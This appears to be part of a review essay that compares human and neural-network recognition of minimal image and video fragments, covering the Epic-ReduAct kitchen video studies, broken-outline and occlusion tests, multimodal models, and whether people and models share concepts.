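In the follow-up paper *What Can Human Minimal Videos Tell Us About Dynamic Recognition Models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) tested networks trained on ordinary video clips. For one typical minimal video, 75 percent of people named the action correctly, but it was not among the network's top ten answers.

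The unfamiliar format could explain that failure, so the researchers trained a network on 25 tiny clips of rowing and 10,000 tiny clips of other things. The trained network separated new rowing clips from others with an average precision of 0.94. But it scored 30 clips of other things above most of the rowing clips, and people mistook none of those 30 for rowing. This comparison favours people, because the researchers chose the 30 clips from the network's mistakes.

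Ben-Yosef and colleagues then tested 20 minimal rowing videos, 20 versions reduced in space and 20 reduced in time. Human recognition fell by 63 percentage points when the videos were reduced in space and by 68 when they were reduced in time. The researchers describe the drops in the network's scores as significantly smaller, but give no figures. They had also selected videos that showed a large drop in human recognition.

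The evidence that people and models differ is stronger for space than for time. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* describes the 2020 work as finding no significant difference between people and models when frames were removed.

### Cropping kitchen videos

*Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger set of video fragments called Epic-ReduAct. It comes from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of kitchen videos filmed with head-mounted cameras. The same group published two more papers in 2026. *Human-AI Divergence* compares people with a model, and *Seeing Just Enough* (Rybansky, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues, 2026) analyses the human results in more detail.

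The researchers chose 36 videos whose actions people named consistently. Half were "Easy", meaning that a model called MOFO had identified the action with more than 60 percent confidence. The other half were "Hard", meaning that the correct action was not among MOFO's top five answers. The search then worked as follows:

1. Crop the video to the area that contains the action. This is level 0.
2. Make four overlapping crops, one at each corner, and show each to 20 people. They type an action and an object in up to three words.
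3. Crop again wherever more than half of the viewers are right, continuing down to level 7 if necessary.
4. Record a crop as minimal if all four of its descendants fail.
5. Scramble the order of frames in each minimal fragment and test it on new people.

A language program scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the name people gave the whole video. It gave extra weight to the action, so "pouring milk" counted as closer to "pouring water" than to "opening milk". The researchers had to correct its scores for some pairs, such as "open" and "close".

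The cropping involved 3,800 participants and the scrambling another 560. The search found 474 minimal fragments, which on average covered 3.6 percent of the original frame.

Rybansky and colleagues say that the first step removed 40 percent of the frame and later steps removed 30 percent. These percentages fit the fragment sizes they report only if they apply to width and height rather than area. The starting frames had about 155,000 pixels, and most minimal fragments were reached after three or four steps. Reducing the area by those percentages would leave about 45,000 pixels after three steps or 32,000 after four, but the average fragment had only about 10,200. Reducing the width and height instead would leave about 13,000 or 6,500. Each later step therefore probably removed about half the area, compared with 36 percent in the image search.

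Human recognition fell by an average of 37 points from a minimal fragment to its descendants. The 57-point drop for still images is not directly comparable, because it uses only the least recognised descendant. The 43-point drop for minimal videos reduced in space is a closer match.

To keep the search manageable, the researchers assumed without testing that many crops were unrecognisable, for example because they lay inside a larger crop already counted as unrecognisable. They had no measured recognition rate for 2,393 of the 5,077 crops they counted this way. Some fragments may therefore count as minimal partly because of this assumption.

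### How much the model's confidence fell

The researchers gave the same crops to Side4Video, a model that adds a small trainable video network to a large image model. It had trained on 67,179 other clips from EPIC-KITCHENS and used eight frames from each clip.

The researchers matched the model's threshold to the human recognition rate, as Ullman and colleagues had done, but separately for each verb. For "put", people named 59 percent of the minimal fragments on average, so they set the threshold at 0.15, because the model's confidence was above that for 59 percent of the fragments. For the fragments above the threshold, they then averaged the drop in confidence from each fragment to its reduced versions.

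The table shows the average drop in percentage points. A negative number means that confidence rose.

| Verb | People, cropping | Model, cropping | People, scrambling | Model, scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 42.9 | −2.3 | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| Cut | 36.6 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Hang | 40.5 | 0.3 | 35.6 | −1.5 |
| Insert | 40.0 | 0.4 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Open | 38.1 | 5.4 | 23.6 | 14.4 |
| Peel | 38.2 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 0.1 |
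| Pour | 32.2 | 0.1 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| Put | 35.5 | −1.1 | 24.2 | 10.1 |
| Remove | 31.4 | 5.7 | 20.0 | −2.5 |
| Serve | 42.9 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Take | 39.0 | 15.1 | 26.7 | 15.5 |
| Turn off | 38.8 | 5.4 | 35.8 | 5.7 |
| Turn on | 31.1 | 19.4 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Wash | 31.6 | 3.1 | 14.4 | −7.5 |

After cropping, human recognition fell for every verb, by 31 to 43 points. The model's results ranged from a rise of 2.3 points to a fall of 19.4.

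The text of *Human-AI Divergence* describes the model's gaps as "predominantly negative", but only "close" and "put" have negative gaps in its table for cropping. Another table gives the model's average gap as −3.7 points, although the 14 verbs average +3.8. The two averages may cover different fragments, since the figures for each verb include only fragments above the threshold.

A reversed sign is another possible explanation. The 2025 paper tested the same model on the same videos. Its table lists "take" as −19.3 for Easy videos and −9.0 for Hard ones, while the later table lists it as +15.1. All nine verbs whose gap exceeds one point in the later table have the opposite sign in the earlier table's Easy results.

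The later table is probably right. In a worked example for "take", Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues find that 59 percent of minimal fragments pass the threshold, compared with 36 percent of reduced ones, although their own table implies an improvement. There is little support, then, for the claim that cropping usually helps the model. Its confidence more often falls slightly or barely changes.

The worked example also shows how much the measure matters. Counting fragments gives a drop of 23 points for "take" in the Hard videos, more than half the human drop of 41. Averaging confidence can hide such a drop, because a fragment can fall below a low threshold after losing very little confidence.

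### Little confidence to lose

As with still images, a small drop in the model's confidence may only mean that it never recognised the fragment. If its confidence starts at 0.001, it cannot fall by more than 0.001.

This almost certainly explains the results for "serve" and "peel". The drop was 0.00 points for "serve" (standard deviation 0.01) and 0.04 points for "peel" (standard deviation 0.04). A model with moderate confidence would very likely have shown a larger drop after losing half the picture. Both verbs appear only in Hard videos, which MOFO had failed to recognise even when whole.

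The 2025 paper reports Easy and Hard videos separately, which allows a broader check. If we ignore the signs, which are disputed, the model's gap averaged 6.4 points across the verbs in the Easy videos and 1.5 across those in the Hard ones, while people's gap averaged 36 and 39. The model's gap for "remove" was 9.2 points in the Easy videos and 0.5 in the Hard ones, and for "turn off" it was 7.4 and 0.2. The model's confidence therefore changed most where it was likely to have recognised the action.

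The human-matched threshold does not solve this problem because it can be very low. A fairer comparison would start with videos that both people and Side4Video recognise when whole, and would report the model's confidence before and after each crop.

Some of the model's apparent errors may also come from the labels. The researchers scored people against names that other people had given the whole videos, but scored the model against EPIC-KITCHENS's original verbs. Among the 237 videos they considered for the study, the two labels were similar in meaning for only 67 percent of Easy videos and 57 percent of Hard ones. For example, a video of someone washing a bowl had the original label "turn-off tap".

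Even so, low confidence probably doesn't explain all of the difference between people and the model. In the Easy videos, the model's largest gap was 19 points and the smallest human gap was 28, although the model's figure measures confidence and the human figure measures a share of people.

### Putting the frames in the wrong order

To test the role of time, the researchers divided each minimal fragment into five blocks of consecutive frames and rearranged them. The first block had to move, the last became the middle one, and no two neighbouring blocks could stay next to each other. The picture content and the motion within each block stayed the same.

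After scrambling, 345 of the 474 fragments (73 percent) fell below the 50 percent criterion. Recognition dropped by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 37 for cropping, so people could often still use the remaining evidence.

The 73 percent probably overstates the effect of order. The researchers did not show the intact fragments to new viewers, and many of these fragments had passed only narrowly. If 59 percent of people could name an intact fragment, fewer than half of a new group of 20 would name it about one time in seven. The search also selected fragments that had scored well partly by luck. Showing intact and scrambled versions to new groups at the same time would separate the effect of order from that of luck.

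The model's average confidence barely changed after scrambling, but the change varied widely between verbs. For "turn on", its confidence fell by 19 points, more than the human drop of 15, so order does have some effect on the model. For other verbs, low confidence may again explain the small change, since the model classified only 48 of the 474 scrambled fragments correctly.

The researchers divided the verbs into two groups. Washing, cutting and peeling look much the same in any order, while order matters more for actions such as opening and closing. Scrambling raised the model's confidence in 60 percent of fragments in the first group and 26 percent in the second. It improved human recognition in 12 percent of fragments in the first group and 5 percent in the second. The distinction makes sense, but new videos would provide a better test because the researchers chose the groups after seeing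 differences between verbs in the same data. Their statistical tests therefore probably make the distinction look more certain than it is.

### What was missing when recognition failed

The researchers also measured how much of the acting hand, the handled object and the surrounding objects remained in each crop. When people went from recognising an action to failing, the crop had lost an average of 24 percent of the handled object's original area.

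The video fragments lost 14.4 percent of the handled object when the model went from a right answer to a wrong one, and almost as much, 13.7 percent, when it succeeded. Losing part of the object therefore does not explain the model's failures.

The 24 percent figure for people also needs to be compared with successful crops. Rybansky and colleagues make a similar comparison, between minimal fragments and failed crops from similar levels. In Easy videos, the minimal fragments contained 12 percent of the handled object and the failed crops contained 8 percent. In Hard videos, the figures were 23 and 13 percent.

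They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of crop apart from 11 measurements, including the visible area of each object and the amount of motion. It was right 63 percent of the time for Easy videos and 60 percent for Hard ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The visible area of the handled object and the strength of edges were the most consistently useful measurements, while the visible area of the hand added little. So the handled object matters to people, but its visible area explains only part of their success.

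The model seems to depend more on surrounding objects, such as the sink and counter. Crops that made it fail had lost 9.7 percent of these objects' area, compared with 5.9 percent for crops that corrected a wrong answer. The difference is small, but two crops of the same "put" video illustrate this dependence. One kept most of the hand and the handled object but lost 96 percent of the surrounding objects, and the model changed its answer to "close". The other kept 79 percent of the surrounding objects but only 3 percent of the handled object and less than 1 percent of the hand, and the model still answered "put".

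People use context too. In *Primed for Action*, viewers saw a cue, called a prime, before each minimal fragment. They recognised the fragments with 78 percent accuracy after an intact prime and 57 percent after a scrambled one. The search for human-minimal fragments deliberately removes most of the context, so it doesn't measure how much people rely on context in a whole video.

### Why one crop made the model more confident

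In another "put" video, cropping increased the model's confidence from 39 to 56 percent, although people could no longer recognise the action. The smaller crop contained less than 2 percent of the handled object, but about 29 percent of the hand and 22 percent of the surrounding objects.

The group has explained this example in two ways. In 2025, Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues suggested that removing the background let the model focus on the hand. In their 2026 comparison, they repeat the idea that the crop removed distractions, but later in the paper they attribute the increase to surrounding objects and fine visual details, which survived the crop better than the hand did.

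The crop changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could blank out only the hand, then only the surrounding objects, and see which change lowers the model's confidence in "put".

The model may also favour "put" when it has little evidence. In the 237 videos the researchers considered, putting, placing and turning on formed the largest group of actions. If the model is also fairly confident in "put" when shown a blank clip or random pieces of kitchen, we can learn little from the increase about how it recognises this action.

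### Searching from the model's side

All the minimal fragments in Epic-ReduAct come from tests on people, so, as with still images, the model's confidence might drop just as suddenly on other crops.

Researchers could start looking for model-minimal fragments in the existing results, where Side4Video went from a right answer to a wrong one 866 times as the crops became smaller. A crop would be minimal for the model if the model classified it correctly but got all four of its descendants wrong. A complete search would also have to follow crops that people failed to recognise, and researchers would then need to show people the fragments it found.

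The study tested only one model, so the model's reliance on surrounding objects could come from its design or from its training on kitchen videos. Running the same search on several models, especially if some were trained on other kinds of video, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The human test also needs to include smaller crops taken from the ones people failed to recognise. The model went from a wrong answer back to a right one 257 times, but the researchers could not look for such recoveries in people because they stopped cropping once people failed. They report that people rarely recovered in a pilot experiment. A larger check could show 300 of these smaller crops to 20 people each. This would require 6,000 answers, or only about 170 participants if each sees one crop from each of the 36 videos.

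## Whether scale or training brings models closer to people

Most of the networks compared with people so far are small or old. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from 50,000 photographs and standard ImageNet networks from about 1.3 million, while the largest recent datasets contain billions of images. The mismatch with people might therefore shrink if developers train models on more data or in different ways.

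Most of the evidence about larger models comes from a different kind of test, described below, in which the researcher decides in advance what to remove and gives people and models the same damaged pictures. In a search for minimal fragments, each answer determines which piece comes next, so the search ends at the observer's own limit. The fixed test is fairer in one way, because nobody has selected the pictures to suit either side. But it measures how accuracy falls as a picture loses content, not which piece is enough for recognition, so two systems can get the same score from different parts of the picture.

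### Objects in broken outline

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on contour integration, the ability to join separate pieces of an outline into one shape. It used 48 objects without backgrounds, four from each of 12 categories, such as truck, pan, banana and boot.

A program replaced each object's outline with small separate marks, either short line segments that follow the direction of the outline or dots, which have no direction. The pictures had nine levels of detail. The fullest, called 100 percent, had as many marks as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12 percent of that number.

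Half of the participants saw segments and half saw dots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Participants then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8 percent of the time.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. Where possible, they converted a network's ordinary ImageNet prediction into one of the 12 categories. They also fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal features, using 120 example pictures at each level, so this second method included some training on the format.

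The table shows approximate accuracies, calculated from the curves that the researchers fitted to the results for people and for 528 ready-made networks.

| Share of marks | People | Networks, ordinary answers | Networks, fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

The networks' main weakness is that they gain so little from extra marks. Doubling the number of marks raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people but only 6 for networks with a fitted classifier. The paper describes models as barely above chance at 35 percent of the marks, even with that classifier, but its own curve shows them at about four times chance. Most of the networks did well on complete outlines, so the loss of colour and texture does not explain their failure on fragmented ones.

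Participants saw the same 48 objects at every level, starting with the sparsest pictures, whereas in the search for human-minimal fragments nobody sees two versions of a picture. To check whether seeing the objects repeatedly helped, the researchers showed ten new people only the fullest broken outlines, along with the complete outlines and photographs. The new group did about as well as the original participants, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

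People recognised segments better than dots, by almost two standard deviations. Models did too, but by a smaller margin. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the integration bias and take it as a sign that an observer is joining the marks into a contour.

### The effect of more data

A network's accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the size of its training set and 0.33 with the amount of computation per image. The type of network mattered little on average. According to Lonnqvist and colleagues, models begin to approach human accuracy only with training sets of about 5 billion images.

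People scored 59 percent on average across all the levels, the complete outlines and the colour photographs. The best network scored 55 percent with a fitted classifier, but no network scored above 36 percent with its ordinary answers. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, came close to human accuracy without any fitting.

These correlations do not prove that more data causes the improvement. Some of the networks had learned from only about 500 pictures and probably recognised little in whole photographs either, so part of the correlation reflects general recognition ability. The researchers trained 514 networks, but on no more than about 14 million images each. For the range where models approach people, they relied on networks that other groups had trained in different ways.

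The integration bias raises a similar problem. It was larger in more accurate networks, and the researchers conclude that contour integration underlies human-like recognition. But a network that guesses on both segments and dots has a bias near zero by definition, so some link with accuracy is unavoidable. The bias also had a correlation of 0.67 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so it may just be a sign of a better network.

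The content of the training images matters as well as their number. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They continued training one copy on 100,000 natural photographs, and another on versions of the same photographs that kept much of the texture but disrupted the overall form. Both copies then filled in the missing edges of simple shapes. The first copy scored 0.52 and the second 0.26 for how well their edges matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The amount of data cannot explain this difference, but the study compares one training run of each kind and does not test recognition.

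Detecting a contour may not require a large network. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025) reports that AlexNet, a design from 2012, can support detection of 12 aligned marks hidden among 256. Naming an object from its broken outline is harder, so a network could detect the contour and still fail to recognise the object.

Even if more data makes models as accurate as people, people may have become that accurate in a different way. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) asked in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* whether people cope with distorted pictures because of long visual experience. They answer in their subtitle that children are "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks".

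### Partly covered photographs

Some models beat people at recognising partly covered objects. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 people and 24 networks on photographs from 16 categories. Randomly placed circles left between 7 and 100 percent of each photograph visible.

The study calls the networks that did best vision-language models. They are image classifiers, not chatbots, and were trained first on pictures paired with text and then on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that language helps these networks infer the hidden parts. But a network trained on more than 100 million images without text also beat people, so the amount of data could be the reason.

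People saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds before a mask appeared. In the study by Benoni and colleagues, such a short view greatly reduced people's recognition of human-minimal fragments, so the models' lead might shrink or disappear if people could look for longer. In the contour study, people did better than almost all the models despite the time limit, which makes their advantage more impressive.

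The models' mistakes also differed from people's. No model matched people on which categories were hard as closely as people matched one another. The best two models reached about half the agreement found between people on which categories were confused with which. Many networks trained without text favoured "clock" and "bottle", whose features resemble the covering circles, so they were partly responding to the cover.

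The colour of whatever covers an object also affects recognition. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid stripes across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. People briefly saw a striped picture and then an uncovered one, and judged whether both showed the same kind of object.

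| Stripes | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Object colour | 87.1% |
| Scene colour | 85.5% |

Among the three colours, only the difference between black and the scene colour was statistically significant. Most transformers also did worse with the scene colour, but older convolutional networks did worst with black. The models had to choose among 1,000 classes, so only the direction of the effect is comparable.

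Given this result, a cross-test that blanks out part of a picture with a black fill may put an older convolutional network at a disadvantage that people do not share. Repeating the test with a colour from the scene instead would show how much of the network's failure comes from the fill.

### Current multimodal models

High accuracy does not guarantee human-like mistakes in newer models either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had named in an earlier study, and 34 of the models were more accurate than the people. It also measured error consistency, which is how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Only four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Because a silhouette keeps the whole outline,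 this test does not show how little of an object a model needs.

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) looked more directly at which parts of a picture matter. They covered about a third of each of 200 pictures with a black patch, in three positions, and asked people and models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, to describe the scene. A region counted as important if covering it changed the description a great deal.

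The multimodal models' descriptions of whole scenes were about as accurate as the best human descriptions, but the models sometimes depended on different regions than people did. The method tests whether a region is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. It also compares people and models by a correlation across only three patch positions. A correlation over so few points is very sensitive to chance, so some apparent differences may be noise.

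Models have had more trouble when a task requires them to separate or complete shapes. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three models from 2024 51 vision tests. The models matched or beat people at straightforward object recognition, but all three scored below chance at matching partly hidden shapes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, printed the two halves of eight-letter words on top of each other, one in red and one in green. People read all of the words, while the best model, GPT-5, read 20 percent. Every word is complete, so the difficulty lies in separating the halves.

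Results also vary widely between models. On partly covered aerial and satellite images in *RRS-10K* (2026), GPT-4o scored 82 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 80 percent, but many other models scored 60 percent or less.

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from familiar objects and found that ten vision-language models often reported the part as visible. The same error could affect tests of these models on minimal fragments. Ben-Yosef and colleagues asked people to label the parts inside a fragment to learn how they interpreted it. A model given this test might list an eagle's beak only because it has learned that eagles have beaks, so the test should also include fragments with the part removed.

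### Larger models, smaller fragments

Larger classifiers tend to need less of the photograph to keep their answer. In the comparison by Kelly and colleagues, EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needed some of the smallest fragments, and the much smaller Inception networks needed the largest. There are exceptions, such as one version of ViT Huge, which needed 16 percent of the image, while the smaller ViT Large needed 10 percent. The networks also differed in design and in the data they were first trained on, so size may not be the cause.

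Kelly and colleagues call the large models "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training images but worse on new ones. This explanation fits poorly because EVA Giant classified 89 percent of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 80 to 84 percent for the Inception networks. It is more plausible that large models rely on shortcuts, which are cues that work throughout ImageNet but have little to do with the object.

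Recognising an object from a small fragment can also be a sign of skill. People do it too, and we don't usually consider it a flaw. The blank areas could also partly explain the small fragments, because the search filled them with zeros, and a network that tolerates such gaps will appear to need less of the image.

Tests in which the researcher chooses what to remove can help separate these explanations, which fragment size alone cannot do. A network that uses evidence efficiently should also do well on pieces that no search has selected for it, while one that depends on a few shortcuts should do much worse when those happen to be hidden.

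The results give some support to efficient use. Tousi and colleagues included a version of EVA Giant, and networks trained in a similar way did best when circles hid random areas. Random circles leave parts of the background visible, so networks could still use shortcuts. Networks with more training data also did better on broken outlines, which are a stricter test because they contain no background.

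Neither result shows that the fragments Kelly and colleagues found are meaningful. To test that, researchers would need to show people the fragments from large and small networks. If people recognised more of EVA Giant's fragments than random pieces of the same size, efficient use would be the more likely explanation; if not, shortcuts would be.

### Remedies and their effects

Researchers have tried several ways to make networks less fragile or less dependent on meaningless fragments. Most judged the results only by accuracy or by the network's own fragments.

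| Change | Measured effect | Tested on human-minimal fragments? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on patches like the human fragments (Ullman and colleagues) | Average precision rose from 0.07 to 0.74, recognition gap from 0.14 to 0.20 | Yes |
| Training on crops (Srivastava and colleagues) | Over 12% fewer fragile regions at the best crop size | No |
| Regularisation (Srivastava and colleagues) | Over 12% fewer fragile regions at the best crop size | No |
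| Ensemble of five networks (Carter and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.1%, and fragments grew | No |
| Input dropout (Carter and colleagues) | Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points but rose by 5.3 to 6.3 on damaged photographs, and fragments grew | No |
| Training on broken outlines (Lonnqvist and colleagues) | Better on broken outlines, slightly worse on colour photographs | No |

Srivastava and colleagues used a small network and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their regularisation combined three methods that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely: keeping its connection weights small, switching off some of its units at random during training, and distorting the images. Regularisation reduced the number of fragile regions, and switching off units helped most. Accuracy on crops also improved, so the reduction was not merely the result of the network failing everywhere,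 but many fragile regions remained.

They also tried making the network insensitive to an object's position by keeping only the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the image. Moving an object against a black background then rarely changed the network's answer, but moving the edges of a crop still often did. Insensitivity to position does not prevent these changes, because a shifted crop gains and loses content at its borders.

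Carter and colleagues judged ensembles and input dropout partly by fragment size. They reasoned that larger fragments are more meaningful to people, because their volunteers recognised more photographs when they saw more of the pixels. But that result compares different amounts of the same photographs, so it does not show that one network's larger minimal fragments are easier to recognise than another's smaller ones.

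The objection is especially serious for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. A fragment that is enough for one network to recognise an object is rarely enough for another, so an ensemble may need several networks' fragments at once. The combined fragment would be larger but could be just as meaningless to people.

Input dropout has clearer benefits, since it raised accuracy on photographs damaged by noise, blur and other distortions. Some of that gain may arise because noise resembles missing pixels. Carter and colleagues did not show people the new fragments from either method.

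Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet plus pictures of outlines broken into segments, dots or both. The network developed an integration bias and favoured shape over texture more than a network that other researchers had trained to do so. Adding complete outlines had little effect, so the gaps seem to be important. King and colleagues trained a ResNet on partly covered images. Training with covers in colours taken from each image made it more accurate on both covered and uncovered pictures than training with neutral covers.

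Another proposal is to have people mark the important regions of each training image and penalise the network for relying on other regions. Carter and colleagues mention this option but did not measure its effect. They point out that it requires extra work from people and depends on heat maps, which only approximate what a network uses. A network could produce a heat map centred on an eagle's head and still classify a few scattered pixels as an eagle. A proper test would measure, before and after this training, how well the network recognises the smallest fragments that people can recognise, and how well people recognise the smallest fragments that the network needs.

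## What a match or mismatch shows about shared concepts

A cross-test shows whether people and a model can name an object from each other's fragments. Whether the result is evidence about their concepts depends on what a researcher claims and what they mean by "concept".

### The claims at stake

Some researchers claim that existing models already have concepts much like ours. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements, each comparing three objects, from language models and multimodal models. They summarised these judgements, which covered 1,854 objects, using 66 dimensions that people can interpret. They conclude that the models' representations are "not identical" to human ones but share fundamental similarities. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations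 from language prediction* (2025) makes a similar claim for models trained only to predict text.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is more general. John Wentworth, who developed it, describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. The hypothesis holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair. Any other system that had to predict the cat's movements would need the same summary.

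As Erik and colleagues explain the hypothesis, most systems learn some part of a shared set of concepts, but not every system has to learn all of them. They describe the evidence for convergence between neural networks as mixed. Convolutional networks often learn similar features, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently.

Whether models share human concepts matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want. A system with the goal of keeping people safe would pursue something else if its concept of "safe" covered different situations from ours. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that the problem is easier if the environment largely determines which abstractions a system learns. A model might then contain an accurate representation of human values, which developers could use as the goal of a system. The same text calls this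 plan far from sufficient. Fragment tests are only remotely relevant to whether a model represents human values, because they use concepts such as "eagle". A match on "eagle" would be weak evidence of a match on "fairness", which has no typical appearance.

### When two learners are bound to agree

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in two parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about them, but each explains the data with a hidden variable of their own, which plays the role of a concept. Call such a variable Λ. It is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

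- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part carries further information about the other, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Thermometers in two distant regions of the gas give the same reading, and once you know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region gives you no more information about those in the other.

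If Alice's variable is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of any variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Bob's variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, which includes Alice's variable because it can be worked out from either part alone. The guarantee requires this redundancy because Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> itself as the hidden variable, and Alice's would then have to follow from that part alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

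In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, any small patch of a bicycle's frame is enough to tell its colour. Because of this redundancy, two searches could return patches from opposite ends of the frame, with no overlap, even if both observers have the same concept of the colour. Low overlap is therefore unsurprising if a concept is natural in this sense. Failure on the cross-test would be more surprising, because an ideal learner could read the colour from either patch.

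However, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the image classifiers in fragment studies. A classifier maps a picture to a label and does not predict the picture, so it is not the kind of agent the theorem covers. Photographs of eagles also contain many patches from which nobody could tell that an eagle is there.

### Range, cues and inferences

Having the concept of an eagle can mean at least three things: knowing which things are eagles (the concept's range), recognising an eagle by cues such as its hooked beak, or inferring other facts from something being an eagle, for example that it hatched from an egg.

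Minimal fragments directly test which cues are enough for recognition, but they test the range of things a concept covers only indirectly, because every fragment comes from a picture of the object. For example, a test that uses only pieces of eagle pictures cannot show what a model does with things that are not eagles.

Fragments can, however, suggest where the range of a concept might differ between humans and models. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) points out that a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" could equally represent "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", so we can't tell from the labels alone which of these a model has learned. If the model's minimal fragments are pieces of white cupboard, the next step is to test whether it also labels a white bathroom "kitchen".

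The inferences that a concept supports are even further from what the fragment test measures. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes how children who learn that dogs bark expect other dogs to bark too. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten confidences and infers nothing from "bird", so it is clear without a fragment test that it lacks this part of the concept. Researchers have more direct evidence for language models. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* compares how models organise concepts with WikiData, a large database of facts and relations, and reports striking similarities.

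Researchers could test cues and inferences together in a multimodal model. They could show it a minimal fragment of an eagle and, without asking for a name, ask whether the animal lays eggs. If the model could name the animal from the fragment but not answer the question, the cue would be linked to a word and little else.

### The argument from mismatch

The case against a shared concept rests on three premises:

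1. A system's minimal fragments show which cues it relies on.
2. A system that fails on another's fragments is unable to use those cues.
3. Two systems with the same concept can use the same cues.

If all three are true, people and a model that fail on each other's fragments have different concepts.

The first premise is too strong. A fragment shows what is enough for an answer when everything else is missing, but a system may rely on something different when it has the whole picture. The premise is weakened further because one picture can have several minimal fragments and because blanked images are unfamiliar. Testing many fragments per picture, with several ways of filling the blanked area, makes the premise more plausible but does not prove it.

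### Failing a test and lacking an ability

The second premise is that a system that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often wrongly assume this. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They have the knowledge, but poor control of their hands may hide it.

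A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

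- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network while people see no difference, partly because human eyes cannot register them. When researchers required such changes to fool networks that received pictures through a simulated retina, the altered pictures also misled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
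- Fit the task to each. Firestone's example is the search in which a network, like people, finds its own minimal crops.

Carter and colleagues' volunteers had the list of ten classes, so not knowing the options cannot explain their failure on scattered pixels, though a lack of practice still could. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites similar evidence that language models can have an ability but fail to show it when a task also demands other things.

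Firestone also discusses the difference that remains when people and networks each choose their own crops. They still choose different ones, so they find different features useful. In Firestone's view, this matters less than a difference in the kind of processing and is more likely to change, as a child's preference for stickers over money does. That ranking makes sense for someone asking whether a network is a good model of human vision, but the difference in features is the main result for someone asking whether the network recognises eagles by the same cues as people.

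The distinction can also make a claim too hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the test. Anyone who claims a hidden ability should therefore name a fairer test that the system ought to pass. For Carter and colleagues' volunteers, that would be the same test after practice.

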